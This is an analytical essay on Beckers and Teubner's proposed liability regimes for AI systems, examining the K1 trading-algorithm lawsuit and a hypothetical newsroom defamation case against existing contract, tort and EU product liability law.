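# Beckers and Teubner's Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence

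## Why the authors say no one is liable when autonomous software errs

In most cases, a court can order people to pay compensation for harm only if they have broken a duty, for example by driving carelessly or failing to perform a contract. This rule fits badly with software that makes decisions its makers could not foresee, because such software can cause a loss even when everyone who built and used it took proper care. Anna Beckers, professor of private law and social theory at Maastricht University, and Gunther Teubner, emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt, wrote *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) about such losses. They propose one set of liability rules for single software agents, another for humans and software whose work nobody can separate, and a third for many interconnected algorithms.

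Hart Publishing released the book in January 2022, although the authors have dated it to 2021. *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (Beckers and Teubner 2023) condenses the argument into an article and states the rules in full. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (Beckers and Teubner 2024) is a heavily revised German edition that adds ChatGPT to the test cases. Beckers and Teubner draw mainly on German, American and English law.

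García-Micó reviewed the book in the European Review of Private Law (*Anna Beckers & Gunther Teubner, Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) and concluded that its proposed rules balance compensation, innovation and prevention well. Ochs reviewed the German edition as a sociologist (*Anna Beckers / Gunther Teubner, Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, 2025) and found it exciting and convincing, though somewhat selective in its social theory and demanding in its legal detail. The abstract of a two-page *Book review* (2022) in the Commonwealth Judicial Journal stresses the speed and scale at which AI systems can create dangers, but does not evaluate the proposals.

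### The responsibility gap

Beckers and Teubner use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where software causes harm but the law holds no one liable because no human breached a duty. Ordinary rules do not make anyone pay for harm alone. Under fault liability, the victim has to show that an operator, producer or programmer breached a duty of care, or that the other party to a contract broke its promise.

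When a human assistant makes the mistake, the victim can often also claim against the person or company that used the assistant. Section 278 of the German Civil Code, for instance, makes a contracting party responsible for the faults of the people it uses to perform the contract. Most German lawyers hold that this section does not cover software, because an algorithm is not a person and so cannot commit a fault that a court could attribute to someone else. Beckers and Teubner cite Germany's Federal Court of Justice and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, for the view that software is only a tool.

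That leaves only the conduct of the humans. If they chose, maintained and supervised the system properly, the claim fails and the victim bears the loss. On page 18 of the German edition, Beckers and Teubner concede that this sounds absurd, but it is not new. They cite a German ruling on a broken traffic light for the general rule that nobody is liable for pure machine failure. In their view, the change is that people now hand more work to software whose decisions nobody can foresee.

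The German edition sets out eight scenarios. In one, a firm uses a care robot to perform a contract and the robot harms the patient. The firm owes nothing if it can show that it used the robot correctly. In another, a doctor and a diagnostic program reach a wrong diagnosis together, and nobody can establish which of them made the error. In a third, a lawyer files a brief citing a judgment that a text generator invented.

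The lawyer's case is a weak example of the gap, because a lawyer who does not check a citation has probably broken a duty and would then be liable under ordinary fault rules. The care robot is a clearer example. Some areas have no gap. Beckers and Teubner note, for example, that the existing strict liability for motor vehicles already covers harm that a car's software causes.

Beckers and Teubner report that the legal scholar Marietta Auer regards the losses victims bear when no one is liable as part of the general risks of life. They call this view almost cynical. Their objection is partly economic, since a firm that never pays for its software's errors has reason to use too much of it, and to use it where control is weakest. They also quote the philosopher Christian List, who warns that companies could delegate high-risk decisions to AI systems and then hide behind the systems' unpredictability.

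Their argument from equal treatment is stronger because it does not depend on how firms respond to incentives. A firm that gives a task to a human assistant may be liable for the assistant's mistakes, but it avoids liability if it gives the same task to software. From the victim's side, it is hard to see why the firm's choice of assistant should determine who bears the loss.

### Why one rule for all software does not close the gap

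Most reformers have proposed a single remedy. The European Union has added to the duties of those who make and operate AI systems. Its AI Act grades these duties by risk, and national courts can consider them when deciding whether someone was at fault. Beckers and Teubner grant that this is elegant, since lawmakers can reclassify systems as the technology changes and leave national liability law in place. But it does nothing for a victim when everyone has complied and the system still does damage. They make the same objection to courts that stretch the duties of care. They are right that a defendant who has met every duty will still owe nothing, but stricter duties leave fewer victims without a claim, so the size of the liability gap depends partly on how demanding the courts are.

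Beckers and Teubner think strict liability, the seemingly obvious alternative, treats a wrong decision as a mechanical accident. Strict liability makes someone pay for harm from a dangerous thing or activity, whether or not anyone acted wrongfully. Legislatures have used it for railways, cars and nuclear plants, which they permit despite the danger because society benefits from them. Most writers on AI liability favour it, and the European Parliament has backed it for operators of AI systems. But software can err without anything breaking, when it processes information and reaches a decision that turns out to be unlawful.

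Strict liability would go too far, because the operator would have to pay for losses even when the software had decided lawfully. It would also leave out many software errors, because it usually covers only bodily injury and property damage, and many errors cause only financial loss. A legislature could write a new statute that covered financial loss and applied only to unlawful decisions. That statute would resemble what Beckers and Teubner propose for software assistants, so their disagreement with supporters of strict liability may be narrower than their tone suggests.

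Product liability makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive now counts software as a product. Beckers and Teubner argue that this liability is really based on fault, though it is commonly described as strict, because on their reading a producer who proves that it met all its duties is not liable. They also find it contradictory that lawyers applying product liability to an algorithm class it as an object but judge its conduct against a standard of care, as they would a person's.

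Other reformers would make the software itself liable as an e-person, an algorithm with full legal personality and its own assets. In 2017 the European Parliament called for a status of this kind for the most advanced autonomous robots. In one detailed version, which the authors quote, a public register would list each machine, and producers and users would pay in capital before anyone could put it to public use. The Parliament later dropped the idea, and the German Jurists' Conference rejected it unanimously in 2022.

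Beckers and Teubner currently reject full legal personality for software because software acts for others. A trading program works for its user's profit and has no business of its own, so full personality would give it far more than its role requires. The money set aside for each machine would lie idle. If liability stopped at the machine's own assets, its programmers, producers and users would owe nothing. They would reconsider if algorithms began to trade on their own account as "digital entrepreneurs". Based on a 2021 survey by the American law professor Carla Reyes, Beckers and Teubner judged that fully autonomous organisations were still hypothetical, but that judgement could change as people use software differently.

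Another weakness of all these remedies is that they work best when someone can identify one algorithm, or the one person responsible for it. Beckers and Teubner expect such cases to become less typical as people and software work more closely together and as algorithms connect to one another. Giving every algorithm in a large network its own legal personality would not help a victim who cannot tell which one went wrong. Making the operator pay every time would be unfair when programmers, producers or a whole industry had created the risk.

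### Why the authors do not want a rule for each technology

The opposite approach is to write separate rules for each technology, such as drones, driverless cars and surgical robots. The Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini has developed this approach in detail. A drone and a driverless car both move through public space with some autonomy, but they differ in their technology, their surroundings, how accidents happen and the businesses behind them. Beckers and Teubner accept that such rules can build on experience and adapt to particular uses.

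Beckers and Teubner mainly object that legislators would act only where harm had become a political issue. Car makers might then face strict liability while hospital patients had no protection against a faulty algorithm, and the difference would reflect publicity and each industry's lobbying power. This would violate equal treatment, the principle that the law should treat similar cases alike, and technology neutrality, which forbids lawmakers to burden one technology more than another that does the same job. In practice, such rules also arrive late. Beckers and Teubner point out that ChatGPT reached the market while the EU institutions were still working on the AI Act, and that the Act's definition of an AI system did not fit ChatGPT well.

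In the 2023 article, Beckers and Teubner allow special rules that depart from neutrality for overriding reasons of policy, but whoever wants one must justify it. This exception matters because existing law already treats cars differently from most other machines. In a review, García-Micó confusingly calls Beckers and Teubner's scheme a "sectorial approach", meaning its division by social role, not by product or industry.

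### From machine behaviour to liability

Beckers and Teubner's middle course begins with a typology that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019. It distinguishes the individual behaviour of a single algorithm in its environment from hybrid behaviour, which arises in close interaction between humans and machines, and collective behaviour, which arises among many machines.

Beckers and Teubner refuse to derive liability rules directly from this typology. They think many reformers make that mistake when they infer from a computer's technical properties who should pay. The same program can have quite different roles. In the German edition's scenarios, they list text-writing by generative AI among the tasks that a firm can delegate under a contract. They also mention repeated exchanges with ChatGPT, where nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's. The underlying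 technology may be identical in both cases, but people use it differently and expect different things of it.

Beckers and Teubner therefore place what they call a socio-digital institution between technology and law. This is a settled set of social expectations about how software behaves in a given kind of use. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they count expectations as institutionalised once people can assume a consensus behind them. The social sciences are needed to identify these expectations and the risks that come with them. They value economics for explaining how liability affects care and the amount of risky activity, but consider it insufficient alone because it gives relatively little weight to compensation for victims, damage to public institutions and ecological harm.

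Beckers and Teubner link individual machine behaviour to the institution of digital assistance, in which a person or an organisation hands a task to an algorithm that carries it out with some independence. They call this algorithm an actant, a term from the sociologist Bruno Latour, because people treat it as acting on someone's behalf. Digital assistance creates an autonomy risk because the user has delegated the decision and can no longer control it.

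Hybrid behaviour occurs in human-machine associations, or hybrids. People and software work together so closely that their decisions belong to the group, much as a company's decisions are not always just those of its individual directors. This creates the association risk, in which a harmful decision emerges from the joint work and nobody can trace it to a particular human or algorithm.

Beckers and Teubner match collective machine behaviour with the institution of digital interconnection. Many algorithms react to one another without human intervention, and they affect people who have no dealings with any of them. The English edition calls such a group a crowd, and the later texts call it a swarm. Its danger is the interconnection risk, which is society's exposure to an opaque network that no one controls. Here Beckers and Teubner come close to the shortcut they criticise in others. They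 describe collective machine behaviour as "a purely technological matter", and where people have no dealings with the algorithms, it is hard to say which settled expectations make up the institution.

Real cases can also be hard to classify. García-Micó, a favourable and careful reader, gives Google's autocomplete function as an example of interconnection, whereas Beckers and Teubner use it in the 2023 article to illustrate the dangers of digital assistants. This difference could change which liability rules apply.

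Beckers and Teubner propose a different liability regime for each risk. Principal-agent liability, which the English book calls vicarious liability, makes the user liable for the software's wrongful decision as if a human assistant had made it. Network liability, also called enterprise liability, attributes the wrong to the hybrid and makes its members pay. Fund liability compensates victims from a fund that the industry pays for. The algorithm's legal status depends on its role. As an assistant, it receives limited legal personhood, which lets it perform only certain legal acts, such as making or breaching a contract for a principal, and gives it no assets or rights of its own.

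| Regime | Machine behaviour | Risk | Who pays | Legal status of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent liability | Individual | Autonomy | The user | Limited legal personhood |
| Network liability | Hybrid | Association | The members of the network, usually the producer first | Member of the network |
| Fund liability | Collective | Interconnection | The industry, through a fund | Part of a risk pool, with no personhood |

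The regimes apply in a fixed order. A victim can still sue a person or firm for breaking its own duties, or bring a product liability claim. If no human has broken a duty, the victim turns to principal-agent liability. Network liability applies only if the conditions for principal-agent liability are not met, and the fund pays only if neither of the other regimes applies. As it becomes harder to identify who or what made the wrong decision, more parties share the payment, from one user to a network and then to an industry.

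## The trading algorithm that lost over $20 million and the liability of its user

Beckers and Teubner illustrate principal-agent liability with K1, a trading system whose losses led to a lawsuit in London. In March 2017 Raffaele Costa, who had spent much of his career selling investment funds, met the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan over lunch in Dubai. Costa described a fund that would leave all its trading to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), which draws on court filings. The Austrian company 42.cx had developed K1 to search news and social media, estimate investors' mood and predict the price of US stock futures, contracts to buy or sell at a later date for a price fixed now.

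Li eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion, made up of $250 million of Li's own money and the rest borrowed from Citigroup. Trading began in late 2017 and soon lost money. On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index, predicting that the index would rise. Then new figures showed that US inflation had risen faster than expected, and the index fell. The position reached its stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses. With the limit at 1.4 per cent, the sale cost $20.5 million, or about 8 per cent of Li's own stake. The index recovered within hours.

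### How the lawsuit differs from the authors' account

Beckers and Teubner write that Li sued Costa, whom they call an investment broker, for $23 million over the computer's failures. The lawsuit was actually between their companies. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), an analysis by lawyers who had read both sides' pleadings, explains that Costa's firm Tyndaris, which managed the account, sued first for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's investment company, VWM, then counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that it had invested because Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

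Misrepresentation concerns what people said before the contract. Li's side alleged, for instance, that Costa had exaggerated the qualifications of K1's builders. The pleadings also questioned whether Tyndaris had used K1 as a prudent manager would, which is also a matter of human conduct. The parties settled in May 2020, according to the London law firm Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no court ruled on any of these issues. Beckers and Teubner do not mention the settlement in their 2023 article.

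They also treat the stop-loss as K1's decision, although the parties disputed this. Li said Costa had promised that K1 would set the level each day by "deep-learning capability", while Costa said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told reporters that K1 was not designed to set stop-losses and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on its signals. If a person chose the 1.4 per cent limit, ordinary fault liability might cover the loss.

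The case is therefore more useful as a hypothetical in which Tyndaris described K1 honestly, tested it properly and let it choose its own stop-loss. Beckers and Teubner likewise consider K1's conduct only if Li cannot prove that Costa breached a duty.

### The five conditions

First, a person or organisation must have delegated a task to the software. Tyndaris is the principal because it had agreed to manage the account and used K1 to do so. If Li had licensed K1 and traded with it directly, Li would have been the principal and would have had no one to claim against under this regime, which protects customers and strangers from the software but not its user.

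The task must also require the software to make autonomous decisions. Under Teubner's test in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2019), the software must choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria, and its programmer must be unable to predict the choice or explain it afterwards. Teubner deliberately does not require consciousness, full artificial intelligence or the ability to learn without help. A fixed limit typed in by a person would fail this test, but K1's choice to buy, sell or stay out of the market might well pass. On some days K1 made no trade because it found no strong trend.

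The third condition is that the software acted wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain. This separates the regime from fault liability, since a programmer who could have foreseen the error may have had a duty to prevent it. It would also put Li in the awkward position of arguing that nobody could have foreseen K1's mistake and, in the alternative, that Tyndaris should have. Lawyers often plead inconsistent claims, but Beckers and Teubner do not say in the article who loses if the evidence is unclear. That could decide many cases, because victims rarely have access to the code.

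The fourth condition is that the software's action breaches a duty of care in contract or tort (the law of wrongs outside contract). This is the hardest condition to apply to a losing trade.

Finally, the victim must prove that the action caused the loss. This is easy to show for K1, because the sale turned a temporary fall into a permanent loss. The amount of the loss is harder to settle, because Li could say that the position would have recovered by the afternoon, but a manager with a different stop-loss might have sold at another bad moment.

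If a victim meets all five conditions, the user alone is liable under this regime. Ochs quotes page 169 of the German edition, where Beckers and Teubner write that the user answers for a software assistant to the same extent as for a human one. But under German tort law, an employer can escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised a worker carefully, and the rules in the 2023 article include no such defence. A German firm could therefore owe damages in tort for its software where it would owe nothing for an employee.

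The other consequence is that compensation follows the ordinary principles of contract and tort and is not limited to injury and property damage. Li needs this rule because the whole loss was financial. The rule would help someone without a contract less, and they might still recover nothing, because German tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss.

### When a losing trade is a wrongful decision

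A manager who promises reasonable care and skill can lose money without breaching that duty, and Tyndaris's lawyers stressed that Costa had never guaranteed a profit. Beckers and Teubner nevertheless state, without giving reasons, that K1's stop-loss order was an unlawful decision. They need a reason, because the requirement of a wrongful decision separates their proposal from strict liability.

Courts usually judge carelessness by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. A "reasonable algorithm" standard applies the same comparison to software. The phrase is the title of a 2018 article by the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, which Beckers and Teubner cite among works that would hold a human principal liable for software acting as an agent. A court would examine the program's decision, the information available and the alternatives, without having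 to find an intention or a careless state of mind inside the program. Teubner expects few problems with this approach, since private law already judges people largely by objective standards.

Li's lawyers called the stop-loss "crude and inappropriate" and pointed out that the index quickly recovered. They could add that US inflation figures come out on a published schedule, so a careful manager might have waited for them, placed a smaller order or set a wider limit. According to Ochs, Beckers and Teubner's German edition lists the stubborn processing of instructions regardless of context among the risks of digital assistants. A stop-loss that took no account of that morning's news could be an example.

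But when the broker sold, nobody knew that the index would rise again, and a tight limit is sensible on a position of $1.5 billion held mostly with borrowed money. If the index had kept falling, the same order would have saved Li money. On these facts it is hard to call the stop-loss wrongful. Li would probably do better to challenge the size and timing of the original purchase.

The result also depends on the comparison a court chooses. Judges already know how to assess a prudent professional manager. Comparing K1 with other trading software, which might seem fairer to Tyndaris, could have set a very low standard, because funds using AI in their core strategy had earned less than half the return of the S&P 500 in the three years to 2018, according to Insurance Journal. Beckers and Teubner's argument from equal treatment supports the human standard as a minimum, because a firm should not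 owe its customers less care when it replaces a person with a program. If trading software became reliably better than people, a court could raise the standard above the human level.

The contract may settle the matter more simply. Simmons & Simmons point out that an AI system has to perform as well as the parties agreed. If Tyndaris promised a stop-loss that K1 would adjust each day, a fixed limit would break that promise even if many managers used one. Li would then have an ordinary contract claim against Tyndaris and would not need the new regime.

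### Limited legal personhood

The regime applies only if K1 has breached a duty, which software cannot do while the law treats it as a tool. Limited legal personhood would give K1 the capacity to perform Tyndaris's contractual duties, and so also to breach them. García-Micó notes that the English edition uses "limited legal personhood" on page 44 and "capacity" on page 56. "Capacity" is less likely to mislead.

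A similar capacity would let software make contracts for its user. The usual objection is that a contract needs an intention to be bound, which software lacks. Teubner replies that Germany's Federal Court of Justice no longer looks for an inner intention. It asks whether others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration, and whether the party negligently failed to recognise this. Teubner thinks a programmer can build knowledge of the social norms involved into software.

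Some German lawyers object that human dignity rules out any legal status for software. Teubner answers that if delegating decisions to algorithms violated the constitution, the state would have to ban the practice rather than allow it and then treat the decisions as if no one had delegated them.

Beckers and Teubner think courts could grant this capacity without new legislation, as they have done for some associations of people. In 2001, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised the civil-law partnership as a legal subject able to hold rights and duties. Granting software even a much narrower capacity would be a less familiar step for judges, because software, unlike a partnership, has no human members or assets of its own.

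Courts facing related questions have so far avoided this step. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, Singapore's International Commercial Court applied the law of mistake to a trading program by looking to the programmer's state of mind, because the program was "largely deterministic". Simmons & Simmons observe that this reasoning leaves room for a different answer where software acts independently of its programmers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer for a chatbot's wrong advice. Collyer Bristow report that the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and rejected the idea that it was a separate legal entity.

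Some American courts may not be free to recognize an algorithm's limited capacity. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites statutes in Idaho and Utah that deny personhood to artificial intelligence. A court there would have to explain why limited capacity is not personhood, and Beckers and Teubner's preferred name for it would not help.

The regime probably does not need personhood either. Mukherjee and Chang note that Roman law made masters liable for the business dealings of enslaved people, whom it did not recognise as legal persons. Masters were fully liable for transactions they had ordered, but when they had only entrusted a fund to an enslaved person, their liability for dealings with that fund was limited to its value. Legislators or courts could likewise extend the German rule on human helpers to software and attribute the software's errors directly to the user. The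 user would still owe Li the same compensation, though limited personhood makes the regime fit more neatly into German legal doctrine.

### Strict liability and product liability

Strict liability would help Li either too little or too much. It usually excludes purely financial loss, so Li would probably recover nothing. If a legislature extended it to such loss without requiring a wrongful decision, Tyndaris would in effect be insuring Li against falls in the stock market.

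Beckers and Teubner also dismiss product liability, on the ground that Costa had breached no duty under it. A simpler reason is that Tyndaris had not made K1. The natural defendant would be 42.cx. The EU has since revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new version (Directive 2024/2853) covers software however the maker supplies it, except for free and open-source software that developers provide outside a commercial activity.

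The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. Under recital 24, purely economic loss does not by itself create liability. Only natural persons can claim, so VWM, as a company, could not claim even if it had suffered damage of a kind the directive covers. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, almost nine years after K1 started trading.

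The directive does more for someone injured by a care robot. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. They can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules narrow the gap that Beckers and Teubner describe when the harm is physical, but not for losses like Li's.

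The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would not have closed that gap either. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but victims would still have had to establish that someone was at fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. National contract and tort law therefore still decides most claims for financial loss, and Beckers and Teubner want courts to develop that law.

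### Whether the user should pay alone

Some critics think principal-agent liability is unfair to users. The legal scholar Pablo Sanz Bayón, writing about automated investment advice, argues that it puts all the risks on them. Others would also treat the manufacturer as a principal, or the "back-end operator" that supplies updates and similar services. Tyndaris did not write K1 and may have understood its weaknesses less well than 42.cx did.

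Beckers and Teubner reply that each party should answer for the risk it took on. The user chose to delegate the task and so accepted the risk of an autonomous decision. The manufacturer took on the risks of programming, production and monitoring, and can still be held liable for these under product liability law. A professional firm such as Tyndaris can also protect itself by negotiating a right to recover its losses from the developer, buying insurance or charging higher fees.

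Their reply is less convincing for financial losses. Product liability does not cover them, so a manufacturer whose design contributed to a bad trade may pay nothing unless the user has a contract claim against it. A small business or a consumer with a digital assistant can seldom negotiate for such a claim. The user would then bear part of the manufacturer's risk, which Beckers and Teubner say they want to avoid. A statutory right for users to recover a share from the manufacturer would fit their principle better, and the victim could still sue the user alone.

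Recent work on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, gives more weight to users' limited control. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyses these systems using agency law and the economics of delegation. A principal normally manages an agent through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that makes decisions at great speed and scale and in ways people cannot interpret. If Kolt is right, liability may not make a user much better at supervising an agent, but it could still lead the user to delegate less or choose safer software, which is part of what Beckers and Teubner want.

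Mukherjee and Chang start from the premise that AI is property and cannot bear duties. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Because the request was lawful and general, it is difficult to show that the user intended or even foresaw the copying. American copyright law can hold one party liable for another's infringement, but it requires a right and ability to supervise, which the user may lack.

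Mukherjee and Chang propose using the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat the goals the system pursues as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then work out how developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm and divide responsibility among them. In the case of K1, it would ask what 42.cx had built the software to predict, what Tyndaris knew about the software's limits, and who had chosen the stop-loss.

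This method suits the actual lawsuit better than principal-agent liability does, because the parties were arguing about human choices. It could also extend liability to a manufacturer that Beckers and Teubner's first regime leaves out. But it requires tracing the harm to culpable people, so if everyone at 42.cx and Tyndaris had acted with proper care, Li would bear the loss. Beckers and Teubner would still make Tyndaris pay, provided a court could say what K1 should have done differently.

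## The journalists who worked with software and the liability of the whole network

In 2016 an international group of journalists published the Panama Papers, a series of reports on offshore companies based on more than 11 million leaked documents. No newsroom could have read so many files without software. Beckers and Teubner adapt this investigation to illustrate network liability. In their version, algorithms mark, categorise and select documents, and journalists work closely with the results to expose illegal tax practices. The finished story wrongly accuses a person or company of taking part in them.

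The false accusation is invented, so it is not evidence that such harm has happened. In the main text of the 2023 article, Beckers and Teubner describe a real case that they have partly changed, but they call it fictitious in a footnote. It is a thought experiment about who should pay when the software ran as programmed and the journalists checked its output with proper care.

Beckers and Teubner retell the case in a chapter for Heinlein and Huchler's collection *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft* (2024). In this version, the journalists do not know that the accusation is false, and other algorithms help spread the story by ranking and filtering the news. They also raise the possibility that the mistake lies in the cooperation between the software and the journalists rather than with either one.

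In an invented example, the software groups all documents that mention a "J. Weber", as its designers intended. A reporter checks every document in the group and finds it genuine. But two men share the name, and the newspaper accuses the wrong one. A court might find that a careful reporter would have confirmed Weber's identity or asked him for comment, in which case ordinary fault liability would cover the loss. The new regime matters only if the court finds that the reporter did everything a careful reporter should.

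Beckers and Teubner do not separate the case in which nobody erred from a simpler one in which the software or a journalist erred but nobody can find out which. Early in the article, the difficulty is that no one can tell who erred. Later, everyone has behaved correctly and it is "not possible to identify a single wrongful act". In the German chapter, finding such an act is only difficult. The distinction matters because the victim lacks proof if someone erred, but if nobody did, the law needs a reason to call the harm a wrong at all.

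### Why the authors treat the group as responsible

For that reason, Beckers and Teubner draw on two philosophers. They cite David Copp for the view that a group can act wrongly even if each member behaved correctly, and Philip Pettit for the view that a group can be responsible for its actions.

Pettit's best-known argument is about committee votes, but it also applies to a newsroom. Three editors might agree to publish an accusation only if the documents are genuine, the documents identify the right person, and the conduct was illegal. Each editor doubts a different condition, so each would reject the story if deciding alone. But if they vote on each condition separately, every condition passes by two votes to one and the newspaper publishes. The group has reached a conclusion that none of its members accepts, which makes it hard to explain the decision as the sum of their individual judgements.

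Beckers and Teubner extend this reasoning to groups that include algorithms, by analogy with organisations. According to Ochs, they argue in the German edition that once nobody can trace a result to individual acts, the law can avoid a gap only by treating the hybrid group itself as the responsible actor (page 184). Beckers and Teubner say that people attribute actions to a group when its members divide the work, pool resources and give one another defined powers. This is their reply to the objection, which many economists would make, that only individuals act and that a firm is just a web of contracts between them.

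They develop the analogy in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* (2023) and argue that there is no linear connection between individual interactions and the collective that emerges from them. A court could not work out what the group did by adding up each member's contribution. They also ask whether accountability for such groups should be centralised or distributed. An earlier German version, *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen?* (2022), also stresses the "distinct organizational character" of these associations.

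The analogy fits the journalism case only loosely. A company has its own property and a procedure for making decisions, but the reporters and their sorting program have neither. The newspaper has both, and its editors decide what to print, so a court could treat publication as the newspaper's decision without counting the software as a member of any group. The voting example does not fit easily either, because it depends on members who hold views about whether to publish, and a sorting program holds none.

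Ochs also finds a tension in the underlying theory. Beckers and Teubner take the idea of hybrids partly from actor-network theory, which treats people and technical objects as participants in the same networks. Elsewhere in the German edition (page 210), they follow systems theory and place technology outside society. Ochs thinks lawyers need not worry about this, since the liability rules still fit together. That seems right, because a legislature could adopt the rules for practical reasons without settling whether software can belong to a group.

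### What the victim has to prove

Network liability requires cooperation between humans and machines that has led to an unlawful decision. Their activities must be so closely intertwined that nobody can attribute the decision to either the human or the algorithm, or show that any individual action caused the damage. Someone must still be able to prove that the collective decision caused the damage. Weber could prove this if, for example, his bank closed his accounts because of the story.

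Weber would find it harder to show that the decision was unlawful. The law leaves some people who are falsely accused in the press without compensation so that the press can report on serious matters. English law gives publishers of a statement on a matter of public interest a defence if they reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. In *Gertz v Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not make a publisher liable for defaming a private individual unless the publisher was at fault.

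Beckers and Teubner write that network liability would apply whether or not a statute makes news providers strictly liable, but their article does not discuss these protections. If the protections also cover the hybrid, Weber will often recover nothing. If they do not, a newspaper that uses software loses them even if it was as careful as one that does not. American courts would also have to decide whether fault by the group satisfies *Gertz* when no member was at fault. These problems make journalism a difficult case for the regime. The German edition's scenario, in which a doctor and a diagnostic program together reach a wrong diagnosis, would avoid the conflict with press freedom.

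The requirement that nobody can trace the decision also lets the newspaper benefit from poor records at the producer's expense. If it is clear from the records that the software made the mistake as the newspaper's assistant, the newspaper pays alone under principal-agent liability. If the records are unclear, the software's producer may have to pay first. A court could address this by presuming facts against whoever failed to keep proper records, but the article's rules include no such presumption.

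### Who pays, and how much

The court first attributes the false accusation to the group of journalists and algorithms, so it does not have to sort out each contribution. Because the group has no money, the court then makes the members of the surrounding network pay. Beckers and Teubner model this liability on American enterprise liability and on the German *Gesamthandshaftung*, the liability of people who hold property jointly, such as business partners. They argue that the members should pay because they built the network, control it at least indirectly and profit from it.

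In the article, those liable include producers, programmers, traders and the human members of the hybrid. Journalists could therefore owe money personally even if they were careful. According to Ochs, the German edition lists operators, owners, manufacturers and suppliers of the technology (page 199). Under that list, employed reporters would probably not be liable.

Suppose Weber loses €1,000,000 and a court sets the shares at 50 per cent for the software's producer, 30 per cent for the newspaper and 20 per cent for a separate programming company. If Weber sues the producer, the producer pays the full €1,000,000. It can then recover €300,000 from the newspaper and €200,000 from the programming company, so it bears €500,000 itself.

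If the programming company is bankrupt, the producer bears €700,000, unless the newspaper has to cover part of the missing €200,000. If they split that amount in the ratio of 50 to 30, the producer would bear €625,000 and the newspaper €375,000. The rules in the article do not determine which result is correct.

Nor do the texts agree on whom the victim can sue first:

| Text | First defendant |
|---|---|
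| Rules in the 2023 article | The producer |
| Explanation of the rules in the same article | Each member for its own share, unless one company coordinates the network through contracts; then that company, usually the producer |
| Journalism case in the same article | The news organisation or the producer |
| García-Micó on the English edition | The business that has control and benefits most, usually the manufacturer |
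| Ochs on the German edition | Any member |

These differences affect how much Weber receives. If each member owes only its own share, Weber has to claim from all three and loses €200,000 when the programming company goes bankrupt. Under the German edition's "one stop shop" (pages 204–205), Weber can claim everything from the newspaper, which is solvent and easy to find, and leave it to recover the rest from the others. This version is best for victims and also suits the journalism case, because the newspaper chose to publish the story, while the producer only supplied a tool for sorting documents.

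Beckers and Teubner determine the shares by economic benefit from the network and control over it, but they give no formula. The result therefore depends on how a court weights the two criteria. If the producer has 30 per cent of the benefit and 70 per cent of the control, equal weights give it a share of 50 per cent. Its share rises to about 57 per cent if control counts twice as much as benefit, and falls to about 43 per cent if benefit counts twice as much as control. On a loss of €1,000,000, the difference between the highest and lowest of these shares is about €133,000. Businesses could agree on shares in advance by contract, but without such an agreement they would find it difficult to insure against an amount that a court fixes only afterwards.

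The German legal scholar Gerhard Wagner (2022), writing on liability for autonomous systems and platforms, argues instead that liability must fall on those best able to control the danger, because otherwise it will not encourage them to take care. On this view, control should determine liability, and benefit matters only if it helps show who has control. Wagner's principle would probably make the newspaper liable for the false story. Beckers and Teubner's use of benefit is easier to defend as a matter of fairness between the members than as a way to prevent mistakes.

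### Market-share liability and other models

Beckers and Teubner call their method "network-share liability", by analogy with the market-share liability that American courts developed in the 1980s for people whose mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and decades later the victims could not prove whose pills had harmed them. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each manufacturer had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed the plaintiff.

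The reasoning behind that solution does not apply to network shares. A company that sold 20 per cent of the drug probably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries, so over many cases it pays for roughly the harm it did. Courts can also calculate its share from sales figures. But a software producer and a newspaper contribute different things to a single story, and a 30 per cent share for the newspaper does not mean a 30 per cent chance that it caused the error. The drug companies had also all sold a harmful product, whereas every member of the network may have acted properly.

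Market-share liability is thus a good model for cases in which someone erred and the victim cannot prove who, but it gives less support to liability for a wrong that only the group as a whole committed. García-Micó sees network liability as a third kind, between market-share liability and the liability of organisations, which describes the combination well.

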